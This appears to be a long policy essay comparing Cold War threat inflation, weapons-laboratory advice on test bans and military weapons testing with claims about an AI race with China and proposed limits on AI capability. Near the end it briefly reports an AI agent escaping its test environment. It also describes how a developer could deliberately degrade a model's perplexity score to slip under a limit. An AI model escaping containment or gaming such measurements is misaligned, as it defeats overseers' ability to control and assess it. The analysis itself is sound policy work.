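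Weapons makers played at most an indirect part. The report lists ten team members and advisers, mainly professors, military officers, diplomats and officials, plus one RAND analyst. The closest link to industry was the advisory board's committee on the estimates, which consisted of Robert Galvin, who ran Motorola; John Foster, a former Pentagon research chief who had joined the missile contractor TRW; and the physicist Edward Teller, a longtime opponent of nuclear test bans. A higher estimate might have helped Galvin's and Foster's companies, but conviction explains the exercise at least as well as profit does.

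### Satellites and rival analysts

Rival agencies caught errors when they could see each other's evidence. In early 1960 the Air Force was keeping a long list of suspected Soviet missile sites to itself. McFarland, the Air Force colonel who had investigated Lanphier's claim, formally asked his own service to hand it over. Analysts from several agencies then checked about 95 locations and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. One of the analysts, an Army major named Daniel Graham, later served on Team B, which sounded the alarm about the Soviet threat in 1976.

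The rival agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate, but they could not tell who was right without new evidence. To show that the Soviets had few missiles, they had to look everywhere missiles might be. The U-2 had covered only part of the country, and the flights ended after the Soviets shot one down on May 1, 1960. That August, a secret satellite program called Corona produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union in one mission than all 24 U-2 flights had, according to Bird and Bird.

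By the summer of 1961 the satellites had covered enough of the Soviet Union to show that many suspected sites had no missiles. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the Americans and the British, had also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The United States had been ahead all year, and in September the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

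Satellites are good at counting launchers, but they cannot show what a government plans to build next, so forecasts in the 1960s could still go badly wrong. They would help even less with claims about China's AI, because photographs cannot show what a model is able to do. Such judgments need people who will argue over the same evidence. The Senate committee wanted outside reviews to continue, but with a wider range of opinion on each panel. Wallop wanted separate teams that would each make the strongest case the evidence allowed. Either would have been fairer than the 1976 arrangement, in which the board that had criticized the estimates helped choose the critics, and the agencies sent fairly junior analysts to debate them.

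## Is the AI race with China a new case of threat inflation?

American AI companies regularly warn Washington that China could overtake the United States in AI, and ask for help to prevent it. Like the missile makers of the Cold War, they stand to gain if officials believe them. The warning is also hard to check. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

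People use "race" for three claims that need different evidence. Some mean only that Chinese companies are close behind American ones. Others mean that the Chinese government is trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most mental work at least as well as people. The boldest claim is that whoever builds AGI first will dominate everyone else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up.

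### What the companies claim and ask for

In March 2025, OpenAI (2025) responded to the White House's request for ideas for the AI Action Plan. It wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It cited competition with China to support nearly everything it asked for.

| OpenAI's request | How China came into it |
|---|---|
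| A federal override of state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use the same works whatever the law says |
| Tax credits, loans and faster permits for data centers and power lines | If the US is slow, investors will fund projects that the Chinese Communist Party shapes |
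| Faster security approvals and government purchases | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military |

Some of these requests fit the threat better than others. Speeding up AI companies' clearances makes sense if the Pentagon needs models trained on classified data. The copyright request is more self-serving. OpenAI wrote that without the right to train on copyrighted material "the race for AI is effectively over", while publishers, including The Intercept, were suing it over that practice.

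In October OpenAI (2025) told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51, and that a shortage of electricity threatened America's lead. China clearly builds power plants much faster, but they supply its whole economy, so they are weak evidence about AI. Air Force analysts made a similarly weak inference when they estimated the number of Soviet bombers from a factory's floor space.

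Anthropic uses the rivalry to ask for different things. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) called for tighter controls on chip exports, penalties for Chinese companies that copy American models, and more exports of American AI. Anthropic thought these steps could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It has also put millions of dollars into electing candidates who want stronger AI safeguards, so it isn't using China to argue against regulation, though its proposals would still weaken its Chinese competitors.

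Other companies draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Nvidia calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a 2024 California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". When companies agree about a danger but each prefers the remedy that suits its business, officials should be skeptical of the remedies, though the danger may still be real.

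The most doubtful claim on record dates from 2017. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said his company would need billions in federal money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

Officials have since adopted similar language. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that the recommendation rested on "threadbare evidence." *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan.

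### The critics' case

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, concludes in his chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall et al.). He and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

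Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of an AI race dangerous partly because it could come true. If Chinese leaders hear Americans vow to dominate the world with AI, they may decide to race after all. There are small signs of this effect. Transformer describes a 2025 meeting in Shanghai at which a Chinese participant said the American plan had made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. After Anthropic announced its Mythos model, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a machine gun.

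Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose an AI race, or that fear of falling behind could start a war between nuclear powers. The winner could also build a system nobody can control, because companies in a hurry spend less time on safety. On this last risk, they quote a 2025 paper that compares such a race to "global Russian roulette". Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote that paper, had done a great deal to promote competition with China. Schmidt led a commission that warned about Chinese AI in 2021, and Wang bought a newspaper ad in January 2025 to tell President Trump that America "Must Win the AI War".

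Abiri (2025) makes a different criticism in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepting that the rivalry exists but arguing that dropping safety rules would not help a country win. Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it rests on three mistaken beliefs: that a technological lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that a country without rules is more secure. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that gave up its safeguards for speed might soon lose its lead as well.

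Abiri's argument about rules and innovation is less convincing, because much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, and AI companies may respond differently. The argument about short-lived leads is stronger, but it also supports part of the companies' case, since a lead that shrinks this quickly means the rival is close. And it won't persuade believers in the dominance doctrine. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself very quickly. Much of the dispute is about how much a lead of a few months matters, and nobody has evidence about that yet.

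Critics of the race also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The foundation gave money to OpenAI and to think tanks that helped shape Biden-era chip controls, and its former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. That funding would more likely soften Transformer's criticism of the race than sharpen it.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

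The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. Researchers therefore often estimate how far behind China is by asking how long ago the best closed models, nearly all American, were as good as today's best open ones. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks.

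| What the test measured | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 |
| Cyber skills, recent models | AISI | 4–7 |
| Cyber skills, most of 2025 | AISI | 6–10 |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 |

The lag is longer on private benchmarks, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for China's best. Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have started to withhold their strongest models, which would make the true gap smaller, but American companies also withhold some of theirs, which would make it larger.

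On any of these measures, Chinese companies are less than a year behind. OpenAI's 2025 statement that the lead was narrow fairly reflected the evidence. A model a few months behind can also do real damage. In an October 2026 report listed under *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates.

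Overtaking the United States would be much harder. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings, while American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies keep up by using American technology, including smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Federal prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

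Anthropic also blames distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It says Chinese companies use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. It also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door" for the country's AI companies. The White House has published a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill to address it.

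This attention from Washington gives the companies' complaints official support, but it doesn't settle how much distillation matters. To judge the scale of the problem, the government probably needs records from the AI companies, which can see which accounts are harvesting their models' answers but would also benefit from a crackdown. Anthropic calls distillation "illicit" and compares it to industrial espionage, yet it also asks Congress to clarify that it is illegal. If distillation explains most of China's progress, the threat looks different from the one OpenAI described, because companies that depend on copying can stay close behind but would need some other advantage to get ahead.

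### What Beijing's plans contain

OpenAI's claim about 2030 has a source. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. But the newer plans that Transformer examined are mostly about using AI throughout the economy. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will explore its "development paths". China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies whose benefits came from wide use and not from one country's early monopoly.

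Beijing's published plans cannot rule out a secret program to build AGI, and a government might well hide one. But such a program would need enormous computing power, and Transformer found no concerted move by Beijing to centralize control of the country's computing power. That is better evidence than the wording of the plans. Critics can also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on advanced chips and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Officials who truly expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would be unlikely to let a rival buy the chips to build it.

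But the rivalry is broader than AGI. Brookings notes that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for offense and defense. Anthropic says China's military is already using DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and it documents AI's use in surveillance and repression in Xinjiang. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's main goal. In a Hoover Institution paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

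The public evidence supports the view that the AI contest with China is close and serious, including in military uses, but not the claim that the Chinese government is racing to build AGI first. Companies that state this claim as fact are inflating the threat, though Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people who make it probably believe it.

### Threat briefings under contract

During the missile gap, a missile company executive needed a senator's help to get his numbers to the CIA's director. AI companies now have a regular channel to the Pentagon through their July 2025 agreements. The Intercept reported that Google is to give briefings on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" in both classified and unclassified settings. Only Google has this task in the reported contracts, but all four companies promised "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which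 they imagine dangers that AI might bring.

The exercises concern the risks of the companies' own future models, not China's intentions. But one subject can easily lead to the other. If a company forecasts that a new model will be able to break into computer networks, the next question is when a rival will have one. The contracts justify the exercises by citing the companies' "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". That description is reasonable, and Google presumably also sees attacks on its own services that government analysts do not.

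Because the Pentagon may also brief the companies on threats, a company could take the military's view, build it into a forecast and present the result to officials as an independent judgment. RAND's analysts had a similar problem with the Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles. Officials could end up more certain than they should be even if neither side exaggerated.

Officials could reduce the risk of threat inflation by asking each company to separate what it has observed from what it predicts, and by having analysts with no stake in the contracts examine the same evidence. They could also keep the forecasts and compare them with what happened. AI develops fast enough that a prediction about rivals' models might be tested within a year.

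### What a wrong estimate costs

An example with invented numbers shows why the accuracy of these estimates matters. Suppose a government can rush the development of AI or proceed with caution. The risk of a serious accident is 20 percent if it rushes and 5 percent if it is cautious. An accident does 100 units of harm. Losing the race does 50, and only a cautious country can lose it. The chance that a rival is close enough to win is q.

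Rushing then has an expected loss of 0.20 × 100 = 20, whatever the rival does. Caution has an expected loss of 0.05 × 100 + 50q, or 5 + 50q. The two are equal when q is 0.3, so a government that wants to minimize its expected loss should be cautious if q is below 0.3 and rush if q is above 0.3.

| True chance that the rival is close | Chance officials believe | Their choice | True expected cost | Cost of the better choice |
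|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Caution | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | Rush | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Rush | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Caution | 30 | 20 |

If the true chance is 0.1 and advisers persuade the government that it is 0.5, the expected cost doubles from 10 to 20. Playing down a real rival raises the expected cost by the same amount, from 20 to 30. Exaggeration that leaves the estimate below 0.3 does no harm, because the government makes the same choice. Inflated estimates are therefore most dangerous when the decision is already close.

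The result depends heavily on assuming that a rushing country cannot lose, an assumption Rendall and colleagues would reject. If rushing only halved the chance of losing, its expected loss would be 20 + 25q, and it would be the better choice only when q was above 0.6. A government that believed q was 0.5 should then be cautious. The estimate of how much rushing helps therefore matters as much as the estimate of the rival's strength, and companies that want fewer rules have a reason to exaggerate both.

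### When better information raises the danger

The rival in the example does not respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every competitor reacts to the others. In that model, accurate information about rivals can make a disaster more likely.

In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each team is given a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the safety level the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

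When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race and cutting safety gains little, but a reckless team can beat a more skilled one when μ is low. The table uses the paper's formulas to show the chance of disaster when two teams each pick their best response to the other.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (μ) | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
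| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when the teams know neither side's skill. A team without that knowledge has to choose a single level of safety, and it takes moderate care because it might win anyway. When everyone knows both teams' skill, the leader knows exactly how much safety it must give up to stay in front. If its lead in skill is D and the enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of D, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.5 it accepts a 50 percent chance of disaster, and with a lead of 0.1 it accepts 90 percent.

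The same rule shows what threat inflation would do, although Armstrong and colleagues did not model false information. If the leader's true advantage is 0.5 but its advisers say 0.1, it takes the 90 percent risk needlessly. The model also implies that an honest report of a close rival can be dangerous. Satellite photographs calmed fears of a missile gap partly because they showed that the United States was far ahead. Accurate measurements of Chinese AI would be less reassuring, because they show a gap of months.

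In the model, a leader with a bigger advantage chooses more safety, which gives some support to Anthropic's case for a longer lead. But real governments and companies may not use their lead that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, given how little concern it has shown about whether a superintelligent AI would do what people want. The model also assumes that the race ends with a single winner, whereas Anthropic describes the competition with China as a continuing contest with no finish line. In such a contest, a country that slows down to fix a safety problem has a chance to catch up later.

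Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. To lower it, they suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries or merge their projects, but note that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share its safety research even if China offers nothing in return, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

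## Have weapons laboratories swayed arms control?

Rivals can also make a race less dangerous by agreeing to limit what they build. To negotiate a limit on a weapon, officials need to know what it can do, whether the other side could cheat, and what they would lose by stopping work. The people who know most about this usually build the weapon and would lose some of their work under the limit.

Presidents had very few sources of advice on nuclear weapons. FAS (1978), the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that all American warheads came from two design laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. Secrecy kept most other physicists from checking what the laboratories told officials. The University of California ran both for the government, so neither had shareholders, but their directors had budgets, staff and a mission to protect. A director who warned that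 good designers would leave if testing stopped was both making a serious technical point and defending the institution.

### Carter and the test ban

President Jimmy Carter wanted a comprehensive test ban, a treaty against all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that existing treaties allowed. In July 1978 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Paul Warnke, who ran the arms control agency, wrote to Carter that a ban was central to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *The Test Ban Challenge*. They thought it would prevent tests by countries close to having a bomb.

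The U.S. military had opposed a nuclear test ban from the start. In March 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that a ban was not in the national interest at that time, partly because it might affect military capabilities, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). Laboratory directors Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore gave statements at Senate hearings that year.

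In the spring of 1978, General David Jones told Carter's security advisers that the laboratory directors could not stay confident in the warheads without testing them. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records that Jones then acknowledged that the directors had been considering an indefinite test ban. The advisers agreed to ask them about a fixed-term ban, which would be much less risky because warheads deteriorate slowly.

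That June, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger took Agnew and Batzel to Carter to argue against the ban. Agnew later said that he and Batzel had changed the president's mind. During 1978 the United States cut the length of its proposed treaty from indefinite to five years and then to three.

The directors had grounds for doubt. When the United States resumed testing after a pause from 1958 to 1961, it found faults in warheads already in service. But other people who knew the weapons well disagreed. In August 1978 Norris Bradbury, who had run Los Alamos for 25 years, J. Carson Mark, the former head of its theoretical division, and the physicist Richard Garwin wrote to Carter that engineers could keep the warheads reliable by inspecting them and rebuilding them to the original design. Bradbury and Mark had the same expertise as the directors but were not running a laboratory. Their letter shows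 that expertise alone did not lead to the directors' conclusion, though it does not show that Agnew and Batzel were insincere.

The laboratories also changed the subject of the debate. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, described how, amid vigorous lobbying, the argument moved from whether the United States could verify a ban to whether its warheads would stay reliable. Seismologists and intelligence agencies could judge verification, but the laboratories were the main authority on reliability.

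Their advice was only one reason the ban failed. The administration doubted that the Senate would ratify it, and it was also trying to finish another arms treaty with the Soviet Union. Relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the talks ended the next year without a treaty.

### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s Livermore worked on an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that might destroy missiles in flight. It was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile defense program. Livermore could develop the laser only through underground nuclear tests, so signs that it might work strengthened the case against a test ban. Missile defense also blocked a wider agreement. At their Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan refused the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's demand to confine the research to the laboratory in exchange for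 deep cuts in missiles.

Edward Teller, who helped found Livermore and later sat on the advisory committee that set up Team B, promoted the laser in letters to the White House in 1983 and 1984. Roy Woodruff, who directed weapons development at Livermore, thought that Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, were misleading officials about how far the work had come and what it could achieve. Woodruff resigned from that post over the dispute in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

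*Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the government's auditors at GAO, found that other laboratory staff, including Woodruff himself, had made claims similar to most of the ones he complained about. This supports the view that Teller's optimism was sincere, at least early on, and common at Livermore. Representative Pete Stark called the report "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and wanted it retracted, but GAO stood by it, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

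But GAO also found that Woodruff had written letters to officials clarifying what one of the scientists had told them, and that he did not send them because the laboratory's director asked him not to. The director was Batzel, who had gone to see Carter in 1978. An institution may prefer to give the government a single view, but here that meant officials heard the hopeful claims without the correction from the man in charge of the work. Livermore had an interest in keeping a well-funded program attractive. After GAO's report, Energy Secretary John Herrington warned weapons scientists not to air their disagreements in public, which would have made later corrections harder to deliver.

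Better measurements did more than Woodruff's protest to weaken the claims about the laser. GAO (1986) described the laser as a research program with many unresolved issues. It rejected a newspaper's claim that the measuring instruments had a design flaw, but found that Livermore scientists had questioned the accuracy of some test data and rearranged the equipment. By 1988 the program faced budget cuts, and the government abandoned it in the early 1990s without building a weapon.

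Teller's letters probably did not decide the outcome of arms control, because Reagan had wanted a defense against missiles for years and would very likely have stood by the program at Reykjavik without the X-ray laser.

### How the laboratories accepted a ban

In 1992 Congress halted American nuclear testing. Negotiators were soon working on a permanent treaty, and some people in the Pentagon and the laboratories wanted it to allow very small explosions. As in 1978, the question was whether the United States could trust its warheads without exploding any.

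This time the government asked JASON, a group of independent scientists, mostly university professors, who advise it on secret technical matters. The physicist Sidney Drell led the study. Its members included Garwin, who had signed the 1978 letter, and several veteran weapons designers. The group's report, *Nuclear Testing* (1995), concluded that the country could have high confidence in the warheads it planned to keep, and that very small tests would add little to that confidence. On August 11, 1995, President Bill Clinton endorsed a ban with no exceptions and said the laboratory directors had assured him that they could maintain the arsenal under it.

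JASON gave nearly the same answer Carter had received, but its members had access to the secret data, the government had asked for the study, and the study arrived before the decision. The end of the Cold War also helped, because the United States no longer needed a steady supply of new designs.

In return, Clinton also offered the laboratories a program called stockpile stewardship, which paid them to take warheads apart, study how the materials age, and simulate explosions on supercomputers. The program cost about $4.5 billion a year, part of which went toward a giant laser at Livermore. Clinton added that the United States could leave the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a critical type of warhead.

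Critics called the program a payoff to the laboratories, since inspecting and rebuilding old warheads, as Bradbury and his colleagues had proposed, would have cost much less. The laboratories could reply that exact copies become impossible once a supplier closes or a material goes out of production, so somebody has to understand what each change does. Both arguments are plausible. Because the program addressed both the technical worry and the institutional one, it is impossible to say which mattered more.

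The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. One of the main objections was doubt that stockpile stewardship could replace nuclear testing.

### The dispute over AI limits

The heads of AI companies now advise on limits to their own technology, as the laboratory directors did, but unlike Agnew and Batzel, they have been proposing limits. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one.

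Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case for this eight days earlier. A model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose it gave the three words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers also use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

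*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most of what modern AI can do draws on this general skill at prediction. The measure also goes out of date more slowly than tests that models eventually master. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, accepted much of this in a reply on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's record, but objected to relying on loss for limits.

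Kaplan's first objection was that the measure covers only pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers and can add a great deal of ability without changing the pretraining score. The table uses older OpenAI models and Anthropic's composite score of abilities, as reported in Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article.

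| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan also warned that companies could worsen their models' scores on purpose. In an invented example, a company trains its model to reserve a tenth of its probability for a nonsense word in every prediction. Every real word's probability then falls by a tenth, and perplexity rises from 4 to about 4.4. The model is as capable as before, and a little more training would reverse the change. An inspector would catch a trick this crude, but Kaplan argued that subtler changes to training could evade a limit at almost no cost.

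The last objection was that limiting pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

These arguments look sound, and so does much of Pachocki's, but each also suits the company that makes it. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a blog post that welcomes the measure, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while its models improved greatly by other means. OpenAI could therefore expect to keep improving its models under a limit on pretraining. Shared limits would also protect it when it slows down. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people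 AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI's pretraining scores have recently improved fast, so a limit might soon bind it too, and publishing the scores helped its competitors.

Anthropic has its own reasons to dislike a limit on loss. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the company's chart includes an unreleased model from November, with a much lower loss than earlier models and a clearly higher composite score than Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. A limit set near the level of today's public models would block the unreleased one. Kaplan also wants companies to track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measures are closer to the actual dangers, but they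 depend more on the judgment of whoever runs the tests, which may be the company. Yet Kaplan's warning about reinforcement learning also counts against Anthropic, which uses thousands of reinforcement learning exercises itself.

Outsiders cannot easily tell where either company's interest lies, because scores depend on the test text and on how each model splits words. Nobody can yet say which company a common limit would stop first.

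Competition between AI companies gives officials an advantage that Carter lacked. The two laboratory directors told him the same thing, whereas Anthropic publicly explained the flaws in OpenAI's measure within two weeks. But competitors cannot settle the matter, because neither will show the other its training methods and both would gain from a limit that is easy to meet.

An outside group with access to both companies could do better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from using it. Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusions on trust. JASON also worked with secrets,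 but officials who doubted its conclusions could read the classified data themselves. AI companies could similarly give unredacted evidence to cleared officials, who are not their competitors.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators' independence would matter as much as their access.

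Another approach is to limit the work instead of scoring the model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works if companies relabel their projects, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Their approach avoids the argument over perplexity, but it would require someone to inspect the companies' computing records.

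OpenAI's proposal does not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until companies or governments fill those gaps, a better measure would change little.

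## What happens when a technology's buyer also judges its safety?

OpenAI's proposal for limits on AI would need someone to check that companies comply. A government agency is the obvious choice, but the US government also buys AI and wants to use it quickly. The government has often tested technology it badly wanted, and three Army weapons and the civilian nuclear program show how that can go wrong.

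### Three Army weapons

The Army's Ordnance Corps had spent years developing the M14 rifle at its own armory when a private designer, Eugene Stoner, produced a lighter one, the AR-15. In 1962 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered a comparison, and the Army reported that only the M14 was fit for service. Army Secretary Cyrus Vance doubted that the tests were fair. The Army's inspector general investigated and confirmed that the testers had favored the M14.

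Defense Secretary Robert McNamara stopped production of the M14, so the Army had to take a rifle its own experts had not wanted, the M16. In 1964 those experts approved a different powder for the cartridges, which left more residue in the rifle and made it fire faster than its parts could reliably stand. Eugene Stoner, the rifle's designer, later said that officials asked for his opinion only after they had decided. When the manufacturer, Colt, could not get the rifles through their acceptance tests with the new powder, the Army let it test them with the old one, then sent them to Vietnam with the new one.

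Early M16 rifles jammed in combat. They also lacked a chrome lining to resist corrosion, and many units had too few cleaning kits. In 1967 a Marine's letter that reached Congress described dead men beside rifles they had taken apart to clear. That October a House subcommittee led by Representative Richard Ichord concluded that the Army's failure to correct the ammunition "borders on criminal negligence". The Army added the chrome, changed the mechanism and issued cleaning kits, and the M16 became a dependable rifle that soldiers carried for decades. A test with the ammunition soldiers used would have revealed the problem in time.

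From the start, the Army favored the Sergeant York, a radar-guided gun on an old tank chassis that was meant to protect tanks from aircraft. In 1981 it chose Ford Aerospace to build the gun. At a demonstration in February 1982, the turret swung toward the reviewing stand, and the officers watching ducked for cover. In later trials, the radar had so much trouble finding target drones that testers fitted them with reflectors.

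Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican, pressed for realistic trials, and in 1985 Army crews used the Sergeant York gun against simulated air attacks. The Army argued that the gun largely met its contract specifications. But the trials were meant to show whether it could protect troops, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger decided that it was too small an improvement on existing weapons to justify the cost. He canceled it that August, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion and received about 50 guns.

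The Bradley fighting vehicle carries infantry into battle, with fuel, ammunition and anti-tank missiles stored close to the soldiers. James Burton, an Air Force colonel working for the Secretary of Defense, wanted to know what would happen if a Soviet weapon hit a fully loaded one. The Army's ballistics laboratory first tested vehicles with water in their fuel tanks and no live ammunition. According to Burton's memoir, *The Pentagon Wars* (1993), it also fired Romanian rockets with weak warheads.

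The Army could defend part of this, because a fully loaded vehicle may burn up at the first hit, and engineers learn more about armor by measuring many hits on one that survives. But tests on vehicles that aren't fully loaded cannot show how many soldiers would die. The Air Force tried to transfer Burton to Alaska in 1984 and dropped the plan after members of Congress protested. The fully loaded tests went ahead, and the Army then added armor, moved some of the ammunition and installed a lining to catch fragments. Burton retired in 1986. Congress wrote live-fire testing into law that year because of the Bradley, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

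Nobody has shown that a contractor paid for any of these results. The testers belonged to organizations that had already decided what they wanted, and each shortcut had a technical excuse. Rules against gifts and job offers would not have caught any of these shortcuts.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

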